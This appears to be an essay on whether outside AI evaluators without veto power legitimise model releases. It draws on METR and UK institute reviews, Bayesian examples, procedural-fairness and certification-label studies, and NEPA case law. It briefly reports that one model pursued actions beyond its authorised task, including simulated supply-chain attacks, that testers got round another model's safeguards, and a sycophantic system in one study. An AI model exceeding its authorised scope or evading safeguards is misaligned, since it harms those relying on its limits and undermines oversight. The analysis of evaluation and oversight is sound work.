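# Whether evaluators without veto power legitimise the deployments they review

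## What does it mean for an evaluator to legitimise a release?

Outside bodies often test the most capable AI models before they are released to the public, a practice called pre-deployment evaluation. These evaluators, some of them government institutes and some small private organisations, test the model or examine the developer's claims about its safety. Hardly any has a veto, meaning a legal power to prevent or halt a release. They report what they found, and the developer decides whether to release the model. People disagree about whether this arrangement improves decisions and informs the public, or mainly makes the developer's choice look better founded than it is.

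Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows the usual sequence. The company tested the model and judged that it posed a low risk in automated AI research, the work of building better AI systems without human researchers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, assessed the same risk. METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. Nobody paid METR. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic then released the model, along with Claude Fable 5.1, a version with extra safeguards for general use. In the summary of its safety findings, Anthropic wrote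 that external testing at METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

Three other evaluators appear often in such accounts. The US government's institute was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a division of the Commerce Department, and its officials now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also a government body, has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Apollo Research, a private organisation founded in London, looks especially for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

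### Accepting a release and having reason to

Anthropic's sentence about METR may well make a reader more comfortable with the release. The word "legitimate" covers both whether the reader is more comfortable and whether they should be, which are separate questions.

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber called an order legitimate when the people under it believe it is valid, whatever a critic might think. One common reason for that belief is that the order was established by the proper procedure. The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defined an organisation's legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that its actions are proper by the norms of its society. Suchman also noted that approval of an organisation's procedures matters most when outsiders have no clear measure of its results. This applies to an unreleased AI model, because customers and legislators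 cannot observe its safety but can see that somebody tested it.

Political philosophers more often use "legitimate" for a decision that deserves acceptance, whether or not the public accepts it. The public may, for example, welcome a model that was badly tested.

The legitimation effect belongs to the first sense. It is the extra acceptance a decision gets because somebody reviewed it. False reassurance is the part of that effect that the content of the review does not justify. Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager, going only on the developer's word, thinks a model is 70 per cent likely to be safe enough. After hearing that an outside body tested it, the manager raises that estimate to 90 per cent, but a careful reading of the body's report would support 75 per cent. The legitimation effect is 20 percentage points, of which 15 are false reassurance.

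The comparison has to be between the same release with and without a review. If an evaluator finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, people have good reason to accept the repaired model more readily, but that gain comes from the better model and would exist even if nobody had heard of the review. The effect is hard to measure because no model is released both with and without a review. The baseline also shifts as testing becomes customary. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, a legal analysis of US options for testing, argue that developers will want to avoid headlines about a company that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. Once people expect a review, a company without one loses some acceptance, so part of what a company gains from a review is only avoiding that loss.

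A review does not always help the developer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the company's most aligned, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend, and reported that it never went beyond its authorised target in an internal test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that the UK institute found that in a minority of cases the model still pursued actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. That finding gives readers reason to accept the release less readily than if they had seen only the announcement.

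Some legitimation is deserved. Much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential for good reasons and takes an expert to interpret, so most people have to rely on someone they trust who has seen it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for outside auditors on this point. Its stated aim is "justified confidence", for sceptics of the companies as well as for customers. If a competent evaluator examines a model closely and finds less danger than people feared, people should worry less. The question is whether they accept the release more readily than the review justifies.

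Whether an evaluator's review justifies more confidence in a release depends on details that a phrase such as "METR tested it" leaves out. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. METR judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that its tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The review therefore supports somewhat more confidence that the model cannot automate such projects, but not the conclusion that METR found the limit of what it can do. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did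 not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. That review is therefore not evidence that outsiders had checked either.

The September sentence about Mythos 5.1 falls somewhere in between. Two assessments that agree are more convincing when they rest on separate evidence, and much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. METR's own tests were a supplement, so "external testing" describes the smaller part of its work. Still, METR applied its own judgement to Anthropic's figures and publicly set out its sources. That justifies some extra confidence in the release, though less than the phrase "external testing" is likely to produce. Such reliance on the developer is also common. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess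 the properties of a particular system.

### What a reviewer can do without a veto

An evaluator can take part in a review and be named on its report without controlling how the review is done. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise of national AI institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were listed as co-authors of the report, but the records show no instance of Kenya running a model. Co-authorship does not guarantee any of the three things the paper requires for an evaluation to be independent, which are that the evaluator can judge and report without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep the work going over time.

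A reviewer without a veto may still have some or all of six powers: access, time, publication, a claim to a response, delay, and referral to someone who can block the decision. Access and time limit how much a reviewer can find out, and so how much reassurance the review can justify. Access may mean sending questions to a finished model and reading the answers, or may extend to the model's internal workings and the company's records and staff. The developer normally chooses who gets it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute, which had tested Mythos 5, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after an incident during one of the institute's tests, but the article does not explain why the two models were treated differently.

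Even an evaluator with good access may not get to test the version that is released. OpenAI changed the safeguards on its GPT-5.5 model after testers found a way round them, and according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration before launch. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the repair, but the public had to take the company's word for it when a second opinion would have been useful. Findings can also be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, but the observations that METR (2026) published that day dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR disclosed this and pointed readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

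Outsiders can compare the developer's account with the evaluator's only if both are published. The terms of publication vary a good deal, even between the same evaluator and developer. Anthropic could edit the Mythos 5.1 summary before METR signed it off. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that review of its August risk report, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information and METR could tell readers that it had. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR told readers so. Government evaluators can publish even less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a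 US centre that has stopped publishing its research, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has kept its voluntary testing framework, finalised in August 2026, from the public.

The remaining powers bear on the decision more directly. A duty to respond requires the decision-maker to answer the reviewer's findings publicly and give reasons for departing from them. US rules on environmental impact statements long required agencies to answer substantive comments on a draft. In METR's review of the August risk report, by contrast, the recorded corrections were minor changes that METR made after Anthropic commented.

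A power of delay lets an evaluator postpone a decision but not make it. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers voluntarily give the US centre their models two or three weeks before general release, since they doubt that existing law would let a president compel it. Under their proposal, the centre could also refer a model to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency if it found that the model threatened critical infrastructure. If the agency's director then found that a serious incident was imminent, the director could draw on a federal fund to help likely victims prepare. That would reduce the harm from a release without preventing the release. Referral to an official who can block a release is a stronger power, and a government institute may have something close to it even if no statute grants it. eWeek notes that Mythos 5 went only to selected US organisations after a US government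 review.

### Two older cases of review without a veto

Other fields have used reviewers without veto power for decades. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must study and disclose the environmental effects of a major project before deciding whether to proceed, but the law does not require a particular decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks advisory committees of outside experts difficult questions about new drugs, but it need not follow their votes. The table compares both with AI testing in the United States and the United Kingdom.

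| | Environmental impact assessment | FDA advisory committees | Pre-deployment AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The agency responsible for the project or its permit, with comments from other agencies and the public | A panel of outside experts | A government institute or private evaluator, alongside the developer's own testers |
| Who decides | The same agency | The FDA, which can refuse approval | The developer |
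| Who publishes | The agency | The FDA, which releases briefing papers and records of meetings | The developer, and the evaluator where its agreement allows |
| Who can sue | People whom the project would harm, over the adequacy of the study | A company whose drug the FDA refuses; outsiders only if they can show injury, which is hard | Nobody over the adequacy of the evaluation as such; people whom a model harms may bring ordinary claims |

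The most important difference, in the second row, is who receives the advice. An FDA committee advises public officials who can keep a drug off the market and who earn nothing from its sale, although company fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review. An AI evaluator usually advises the company that profits from the release. Government institutes are a partial exception because they also inform ministers and other agencies, but the developer normally still decides whether to launch.

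This changes how much a decision's legitimacy depends on the outside reviewer. An FDA approval would have some legitimacy even if no committee had met, because the agency's own staff examined the data and could have refused. Without METR's review of Mythos 5.1, nearly all the public would have on automated research is Anthropic's judgement of its own product. Impact assessment is closer to the AI case because an agency may be eager to build the project it is studying, but a court can set the decision aside if the study was poor enough. An AI evaluator that thinks a developer has misread its results has no judge to appeal to and no official who must act. It can complain to the developer, and it can publish if its agreement allows.

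## Why would a review that cannot stop a decision make it easier to accept?

People may accept a product's release more readily if they hear that outside experts examined it, even if the experts had no power to stop it. They may assume the experts could have stopped it, think a decision deserves respect if the people who made it consulted others first, or find it comforting that somebody checked. The company also has a reason to like a review, since the experts can take some of the blame if the product later does harm.

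People may accept a reviewed decision more readily because they wrongly think the evaluator could have stopped it, or because the checking itself comforts them. Telling them in one sentence that the evaluator had no such power should remove the extra acceptance in the first case, but may change very little in the second.

### Inferring safety from a release

People are usually right to be reassured when a tested product is on sale. For example, a regulator can keep a medicine out of pharmacies, so a medicine on the shelf has probably passed its tests. But if a product would have gone on sale whatever the tests found, its being on sale is no evidence that it passed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the reviewer's power matters.

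Let *p* be the chance that a new model is unsafe, as a reader judges it before hearing of any outside review. The review flags an unsafe model with probability *d*, and wrongly flags a safe one with probability *f*. The developer holds back a share *h* of the models that the review flags, and releases all the others. The chance that a released model is unsafe is then

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{release})=\frac{p(1-hd)}{p(1-hd)+(1-p)(1-hf)}$$

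The product *hd* is the chance that the review catches an unsafe model and the developer then holds it back, so an unsafe model reaches the public with probability 1 − *hd*. A safe model reaches the public with probability 1 − *hf*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. The review flags 160 of the unsafe models and 80 of the safe ones. What the public can conclude from a release depends on what the developer does with the 240 flagged models.

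| Share of flags that stop a release (*h*) | Models released | Unsafe models among them | Chance that a released model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a veto) | 760 | 40 | about 5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 880 | 120 | about 14 per cent |
| 0 (the developer ignores the review) | 1,000 | 200 | 20 per cent |

The review is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row the developer releases every model. A release there is no evidence of what the reviewer found, so the public should be as worried as before. A reader who wrongly assumes the reviewer has a veto is falsely reassured, because they put the risk at 5 per cent instead of 20.

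Readers who are merely unsure about the reviewer's powers also misjudge the risk, even when they reason correctly. In this formula, an even chance of a full veto counts the same as a developer that acts on half the flags, so someone who thinks a veto and no influence at all are equally likely should put the risk at about 14 per cent. If the developer ignores the review, that estimate is 6 points too low. A developer can therefore benefit from vagueness about its evaluators' powers without saying anything false.

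If the reviewer publishes its results, readers don't have to infer them from the fact that a model was released. A clean result lowers the probability that a model is unsafe to about 5 per cent, and a flag raises it to 67 per cent, because 160 of the 240 flagged models are unsafe. Both figures hold whatever the value of *h*. A reviewer that can publish but not block can therefore inform the public about any released model as well as one with a veto. But it protects the public less, because 200 unsafe models reach the market instead of the 40 that would with a veto.

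The example assumes that the review does not change the model, that readers know *d* and *f*, and that the developer is equally likely to hold back a flagged model whether it is safe or not. Dropping the first assumption strengthens the case for review without a veto. If the developer releases everything but first repairs half of the unsafe models that the reviewer flags, 120 of the 1,000 are still unsafe, and the risk falls to 12 per cent without a veto or publication. Readers could rely on that figure only if they knew how often developers make such repairs.

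The second assumption is the most doubtful for AI, because nobody knows how often an evaluation misses a dangerous capability. METR acknowledged this kind of uncertainty when it warned that its tasks could not put an upper bound on what Claude Mythos 5 can do. If the review catches only 30 per cent of unsafe models, a clean result lowers the risk from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent, rather than to 5 per cent. Readers who know that the evaluator has no veto will still be too confident if they imagine a much better test than the one it ran.

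### When silence should count as bad news

Often the public learns that a review took place but not what it found. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason why this should not help a company with something to hide. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, those with the best goods will do so. Buyers will then expect less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods have nothing to gain from disclosure, so a sceptical buyer assumes that a silent seller's goods are among the worst.

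By the same argument, if everyone knows that an evaluator tested a model, and the developer was free to publish the report but did not, readers should suspect that the evaluator flagged the model. In the numerical example, they should put the risk at 67 per cent.

The argument fails if people do not know whether a review happened. Suppose the developer publishes only clean results, and readers think there is an even chance that anybody outside the company tested the model. Silence could then mean a bad result or no test, and the risk given silence is about 29 per cent. A developer with a bad result is therefore much better off than it would be if everyone knew about the test.

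Confidentiality has a similar effect. If a contract or a security rule keeps every finding private, the reader learns nothing from silence and is back at 20 per cent. The argument is also harder to apply when the result is a long report instead of a pass or a fail. A developer can accurately quote only the favourable parts, and a reader who does not know what the evaluator was asked to examine cannot tell what is missing.

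People may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of what they had not been shown, at least until they had received repeated feedback. The players who withheld information had accurate beliefs, on average, about how the others would react, so they were right to expect that hiding bad news would work.

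Players in a laboratory game can learn what silence conceals because they can find out after each round what was withheld. The public has little chance to learn this about AI evaluations because it seldom finds out what the unpublished ones contained.

### Fair procedure, ritual and blame

People accept decisions partly because of how they are reached. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the most radical version of this claim in *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (*Legitimation through Procedure*, 1969). He defined legitimacy as a general readiness to accept, within certain limits, decisions whose content is not yet determined. He argued that courts, elections and legislatures produce this readiness without having to convince anybody that the result is right. A party to a lawsuit takes on a role, states a position and treats the outcome as undecided. A party that then loses has already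 helped carry out the procedure and will struggle to rally others against the verdict.

The American psychologist Tom Tyler put more weight on feelings of fair treatment. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) he interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended less on getting what they wanted than on believing that officials had treated them fairly, which included letting them put their case.

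In an AI release, Luhmann's account best fits the evaluator. An organisation that negotiated its access, commented on drafts and let the developer print its name will find it awkward to say afterwards that the evaluation was meaningless. Tyler's account is harder to apply, because members of the public take no part in a pre-deployment evaluation and deal with no officials. At most, the evaluator stands in for them. Tyler's account could still apply, since Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, point to research in which people responded to having a say even when somebody else, such as a lawyer, spoke for them. But the effect is less certain for the public than for a defendant in court.

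A third explanation comes from "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), in which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a formal structure because people outside them regard it as proper, whether or not it helps them do their work. They then keep the structure loosely connected to what their staff do. Close inspection would expose the gap, so inspection becomes ceremonial, and people assume in good faith that others are doing their jobs. This explanation requires neither a calculation about safety nor a sense of fair treatment.

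Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied related ideas to the spread of auditing in Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors who could not examine the quality of the work often examined the organisation's systems for controlling quality. In Power's account, they produced comfort. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually called for more auditing, so the failure did little to weaken faith in the practice.

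In the terms of the earlier example, this kind of comfort depends on there being a review, and hardly at all on *d*, *f* or even the result. One sign of it is that people would feel about as reassured by a weak test as by a demanding one. A reasonable objection is that a ritual can have useful effects. A company that expects reviewers may tidy its records and fix an obvious fault before they arrive. Some of the comfort would then be deserved, though the people who feel it could not know how much.

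A review also helps decision-makers if a release goes wrong, because they can say that independent experts examined the product and raised no alarm. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Executives who expect lawsuits and parliamentary hearings have similar incentives.

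Psychological research gives some support to the idea that a good process reduces blame. According to *High procedural fairness*, people more readily hold another party responsible for what happens to them if that party treated them unfairly. Three studies of employees found this connection, and in two of them it helped explain how the fairness of employees' treatment affected their reactions to unfavourable outcomes. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that people care more about the fairness of a procedure when they dislike the result. If that carries over to AI, an outside review would be most useful to a developer after an accident.

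A review protects the decision-maker from blame only if the reviewer did not object. A company that released a model despite a written warning will probably be blamed more than one that never asked for a review. So a decision-maker who wants protection has reason to seek a review that is likely to be favourable, or one whose unfavourable findings will stay private. The reviewer has the opposite interest, because it may share the blame for a decision it did not make, and a published objection is its best defence.

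### Having a say without having influence

Experiments on fair procedure offer the best test of whether consultation helps when it cannot change the decision. In the classic one, reported in "Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice" (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could do so only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the goal, and the rest had no say.

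Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke after it still rated it fairer than those who had no say at all. A feeling of control over the decision explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Some people seem to value being heard for its own sake. This suggests that the public might see even an empty consultation as fair, though the students were judging how someone had treated them in a low-stakes task, not whether to tolerate a risk.

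Robert Folger, whose work in the 1970s helped to show that having a say can make people more content with a poor outcome, also found that it can make them less content. In "Effects of 'Voice' and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity" (1979), he and his colleagues described a frustration effect among people who had stated their view, received a poor outcome anyway, and learned that a peer also thought it unfair. One reason may be that speaking raises hopes. In "Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice" (2014), Hildreth, Moore and Blader found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want.

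Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. One player, who was secretly working with the researchers, divided 20 dollars between himself and a participant, always keeping 17 dollars and handing over 3. Participants who could speak before he decided thought him less fair, and were less satisfied with the division, than those who could not.

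The students' experience in 1990 may have differed because the experimenter who set the goal gained nothing by ignoring their opinions, while the player with the 20 dollars plainly profited from ignoring his partner's. An AI developer that overrides an evaluator looks more like that player, since it earns money from the release, and people who learn of the override may well resent it.

Van Dijk and Lefevere's experiment comes closest to a review without a veto. In June and July 2020 they showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, invented newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra 10 million euros on transport. In some versions the government first convened a minipublic, a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens who heard experts, discussed the options and recommended two measures. The article described the recommendations as non-binding.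 The government then adopted both measures, one or neither. In the comparison versions, the government decided without a minipublic.

When the government followed the panel's advice in full, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when there was no panel, and were 0.45 points more willing to accept the decision. When it ignored the advice, perceived fairness fell by 0.64 points, willingness to accept the decision by 0.53, and trust in the government by about a quarter of a point. Even adopting one of the two measures led to slightly lower ratings than having no panel, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question, although the researchers treated that comparison as exploratory.

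So an advisory body does not automatically legitimise the decision that follows, and it can leave the decision-maker worse off if people learn that its advice was rejected. The article that respondents in Flanders read told them about the rejection. If it had said only that a panel of citizens met before the government decided, some might have assumed that the government had listened to the panel. Readers may also feel snubbed when a government ignores 50 ordinary citizens, but few people will identify with a team of AI evaluators. The sample also overrepresented older people, men and highly educated people relative to the region's population.

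### How much procedure matters beside the outcome

Even when a good procedure makes a decision easier to accept, the effect may be small. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran 27 experiments in Sweden that varied how a group reached a decision and whether participants liked the result. Eighteen used written scenarios, most of them about a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about 290 dollars on average, and decided whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

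Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. Many of the experiments compared a direct vote by the people affected with a decision by experts or elected representatives, which should have favoured a large effect of procedure. Whether experts or representatives decided rarely made any difference. In a further survey of 1,001 Swedish adults about local bans on begging, holding a referendum had no statistically significant effect on acceptance, but liking the outcome had a large one.

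These results also suggest why procedure looked so powerful in earlier research. In all 27 experiments, people who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept the decision. But in 25 of them, people who liked the outcome also judged the procedure fairer, so part of what looks like respect for a fair process is satisfaction with the result. Someone angry about a release will probably find fault with the review too. In separate work on how politicians respond to citizens, Esaiasson found that listening and explaining won more acceptance than following majority opinion, but that people who disliked the policy were hard to convince that anyone had listened.

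For AI, this implies that an evaluator's involvement will do little to win over committed opponents of a release, and that enthusiasts do not need it. It could matter more for people without a firm view, such as a legislator who has never heard of the model or a manager who has to choose a supplier. The Swedish experiments cannot settle that, because most participants already had a preference on the issues they were asked about. The experiments also compared different decision-makers, rather than the same decision-maker with and without an outside reviewer.

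### Labels that certify an AI system

Several researchers have tested whether a certificate makes people trust an AI system more. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found large effects in three experiments. In the first two, 128 and 232 participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with a fictional AI system called MyJob. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. In the first experiment, the label raised their intention to use such a system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

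The second experiment added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by an expert group of the European Commission. Compared with no label, the simple version raised trust in the system's competence by about 2.1 points and the detailed version by about 2.6. The detailed label gave participants no more evidence that MyJob met the requirements. They may have trusted the system more because the label showed them what the certifier had looked for, which would be sensible, or because a longer label looks more thorough.

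The third experiment used a larger sample of 846 people, chosen to resemble the British population. It added systems that recommend music or television series and one that assesses university applications. The table gives average scores on the seven-point scale. The second system had no label in either group.

| | First system, with label | First system, without label | Second system, after seeing a labelled one | Second system, with no labelled one shown |
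|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label worked about equally well for hiring and for song recommendations. It raised agreement with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being" at least as much as it raised trust in the system's competence. Participants seem to have relied more on a generally favourable impression than on careful inference from what the certifier had checked. The gap between the labelled and unlabelled systems may be somewhat inflated, because participants in this experiment read an explicit statement that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate.

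The last two columns bear on the disclosure argument. People who had just seen a certified system trusted the competence of an uncertified one less, and were less inclined to use it, by about 0.3 points on each measure. Their trust in its goodwill also fell, but by too little to be statistically reliable. The missing certificate therefore counted against the system, but the drops were less than half as large as the gains from having one. This fits Ball and Frazier's prediction that developers will not want to be known as the company that skipped testing.

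Older studies are less consistent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites experiments in which labels had no effect on trust and research on online shops in which seals of approval raised it. It also describes a proposed explanation, a "trust tipping point" above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. Bayesian arithmetic gives a similar result. If a reader initially thinks a model has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, no review can lower that estimate by more than 2 percentage points.

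Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not raise trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This suggests that people consider who did the checking and are not reassured by just any check. Yet the same participants most wanted seals based on verification, meaning a check that the system has certain properties, and understood these seals least, so people can want a check without knowing what it would establish. In interviews about AI labels, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also recorded a worry that technical measures on a label might overwhelm or bore ordinary users, and one interviewee wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

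Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Labels raised trust and willingness to use AI. The effect was larger for serious matters such as medical diagnosis and loans, a difference that did not appear in the 2026 experiments. The researchers asked the same people before and after showing them a label, so participants could fairly easily guess the hoped-for answer. Interviewees thought a label could ease their concerns about privacy and data protection but would do less for concerns about the system's performance, which make up most worries about frontier models.

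Nearly all of these results come from people's reports of their trust and intentions, which may not match what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings rather than certificates, in an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy or its effects lowered trust in the system's morals by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and trust in its performance by about a tenth. They had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. An evaluator's published criticism might likewise lower opinions of a model without much changing how people use it.

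The certificates in these experiments also differ from what AI evaluators provide. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third experiment that a panel of experts had verified that the system met certain criteria. METR and the UK institute do not usually award a pass. They report some findings about some risks, and the developer decides how to describe them. Readers might find "METR tested the model" less reassuring than a seal because it is a weaker claim, or they might treat it as a seal. The experiments also cannot show how much of the added trust was false reassurance, because the labelled systems were fictional and their safety could not be measured.

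An experiment on frontier releases could separate the explanations by giving groups of people the same launch announcement, varying only what it says about outside testing. One group would read nothing about testing, and another would read that an outside evaluator had tested the model. The difference in their willingness to accept the release would be the legitimation effect. A third group would also read that the evaluator could not have stopped the release, and any drop in acceptance would show how many people had assumed a veto. Two more groups would read a description of the test, with one group told of a demanding test and the other of a weak one. If both were equally willing to accept the release, Power's description of auditing would apply to AI evaluation too. Legislators and corporate buyers would be more informative participants than the general public, since their acceptance can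 decide whether a model faces new rules or finds customers.

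## What has environmental impact law achieved without a power to refuse?

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, requires a study but not a particular decision. An agency that wants to build a dam, or to permit someone else's mine, must first assess how the project would affect the land, water and wildlife around it, but may then approve it however harmful the effects. Some critics dismiss this as paperwork that makes harmful projects look well considered. Others complain that the law holds up good projects for years, even though it contains no power to refuse them. Both complaints can be true, because much of NEPA's force has come from outsiders' ability to sue over a poor study.

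### From a proposal to a decision

An agency first decides how much study a project needs, a step known as screening. Most actions need almost none. Agencies keep lists of routine actions, called categorical exclusions, that they have found to have no significant effect, and can approve these without further study unless the circumstances are unusual. If an action is not on the list and the agency is unsure about its effects, the staff write a fairly short study called an environmental assessment. If they conclude that the effects would not be significant, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. The agency can also add measures that reduce the harm until it is no longer significant, and then issue a mitigated finding of no significant impact.

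A project with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement. Traditionally, the agency announces that it is preparing one and asks the public which issues to cover. It then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with some alternatives, including doing nothing. Other agencies and members of the public comment on the draft, and the agency answers them, revises the text and publishes a final version. Finally, it issues a record of decision, which states what it has chosen to do.

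*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimates from government figures that agencies carry out about 51,300 reviews a year. About 95 per cent are categorical exclusions, nearly 5 per cent are environmental assessments, and less than 1 per cent are full environmental impact statements. Half of the full statements in a government count for 2010 to 2017 took more than 3.6 years, and a quarter took more than six. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to keep a project below the threshold of significance that requires a full statement, either by making it less harmful or by describing it as less harmful.

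The agency that makes the decision is also responsible for the study, so an impact statement is more like an AI developer's safety report on its own model than an outside evaluation. An outside evaluator's role is closer to that of a state wildlife department commenting on the draft.

Many of these steps came from government-wide rules that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978 and withdrew in 2025 (Behimer and Courchesne, *NEPA Without CEQ*). Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures, and some have shortened the process drastically. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes a procedure the Interior Department created for energy projects, which allows 28 days for a full impact statement. The National Law Review describes a dispute over a mine for which officials finished the statement in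 2025 without publishing a draft.

### How the courts limited NEPA to procedure

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that nobody in the congressional debates on NEPA mentioned that judges might review the impact statements. Officials also did not at first expect to put much work into them. State highway departments drafted 423 statements between June and August 1971, and most were under 15 pages.

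That summer a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, required environmental papers to accompany an application through the licensing process, but the hearing board did not have to consider them unless somebody raised an environmental objection. Judge Skelly Wright found that this made a mockery of the Act, since the papers could go through the whole process unread. As Schiff and Yates (2025) explain in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, he treated the Act's general environmental policy as flexible but held agencies to "a strict standard of compliance" with its procedures. Wright left open a small possibility that a court might reverse a decision for giving the environment too little weight, but Behimer and Courchesne note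 that nobody has ever won a NEPA case on that ground.

In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the Supreme Court all but stopped courts from using environmental impact law to overrule an agency's judgement of how much environmental harm should count. New York City planned low-income housing on a site in Manhattan, and neighbours objected that the area would have too much of it. The federal housing department looked at other sites and concluded that moving the project would delay it by about two years. An appeals court ruled that the department should not have let delay outweigh the environmental objections. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that once an agency had followed the procedure, a court could check only that the agency had considered the environmental consequences, and could not decide how much weight they deserved.

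*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a company's plan to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The valley below was a winter range and migration route for the state's largest migratory herd of mule deer. The US Forest Service compared five levels of development in an impact statement of almost 150 pages, and estimated that the herd might shrink by 15 per cent. The state's game department commented that the loss could exceed 50 per cent. The Forest Service summarised that view in the statement, recommended a resort with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers, and approved the permit.

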